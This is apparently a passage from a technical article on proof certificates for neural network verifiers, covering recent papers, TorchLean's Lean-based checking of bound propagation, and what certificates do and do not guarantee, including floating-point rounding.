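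Later work tries to make certificates smaller and available for more kinds of verifiers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) deals with verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to shrink the proofs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions and proves that a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The example above has two variables, x and r, and uses three. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check such a certificate grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The checker recomputes everything exactly, so the solver's numerical tolerances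 no longer matter.

*TorchLean* (2026) applies the idea to bound-propagation methods such as those in α,β-CROWN. It uses Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. An outside solver computes the bounds and a small checker in Lean confirms them, so the user need not trust the solver. Rebuilding the full α,β-CROWN search in Lean was still under way when the paper appeared.

### What a certificate covers

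A valid certificate shows that one property holds for one network, as the checker encodes it. It applies to that network at its full size, so users don't need to extrapolate from tests on smaller networks. Checking a certificate could also have exposed the pooling error in auto_LiRPA if the checker had encoded the pooling layer correctly, because multipliers based on the wrong bounds would not have produced a contradiction.

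Each answer from a verifier needs its own certificate. A verifier that mishandles one type of layer can still produce valid certificates for networks without layers of that type. Certificates don't measure how many true properties a verifier fails to prove.

A certificate checked in exact arithmetic can be correct for the mathematical function but wrong for the deployed program. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is at most 0.6 in exact arithmetic, but a floating-point program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 first returns more than 0.6. To cover the program, the certificate would have to account for its rounding errors and every order of addition it might use.

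Many verifiers produce no certificates. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that newer tools that offer only probabilistic guarantees also lack them. VNN-COMP's 2026 rules don't require certificates, and Marabou did not take part that year.
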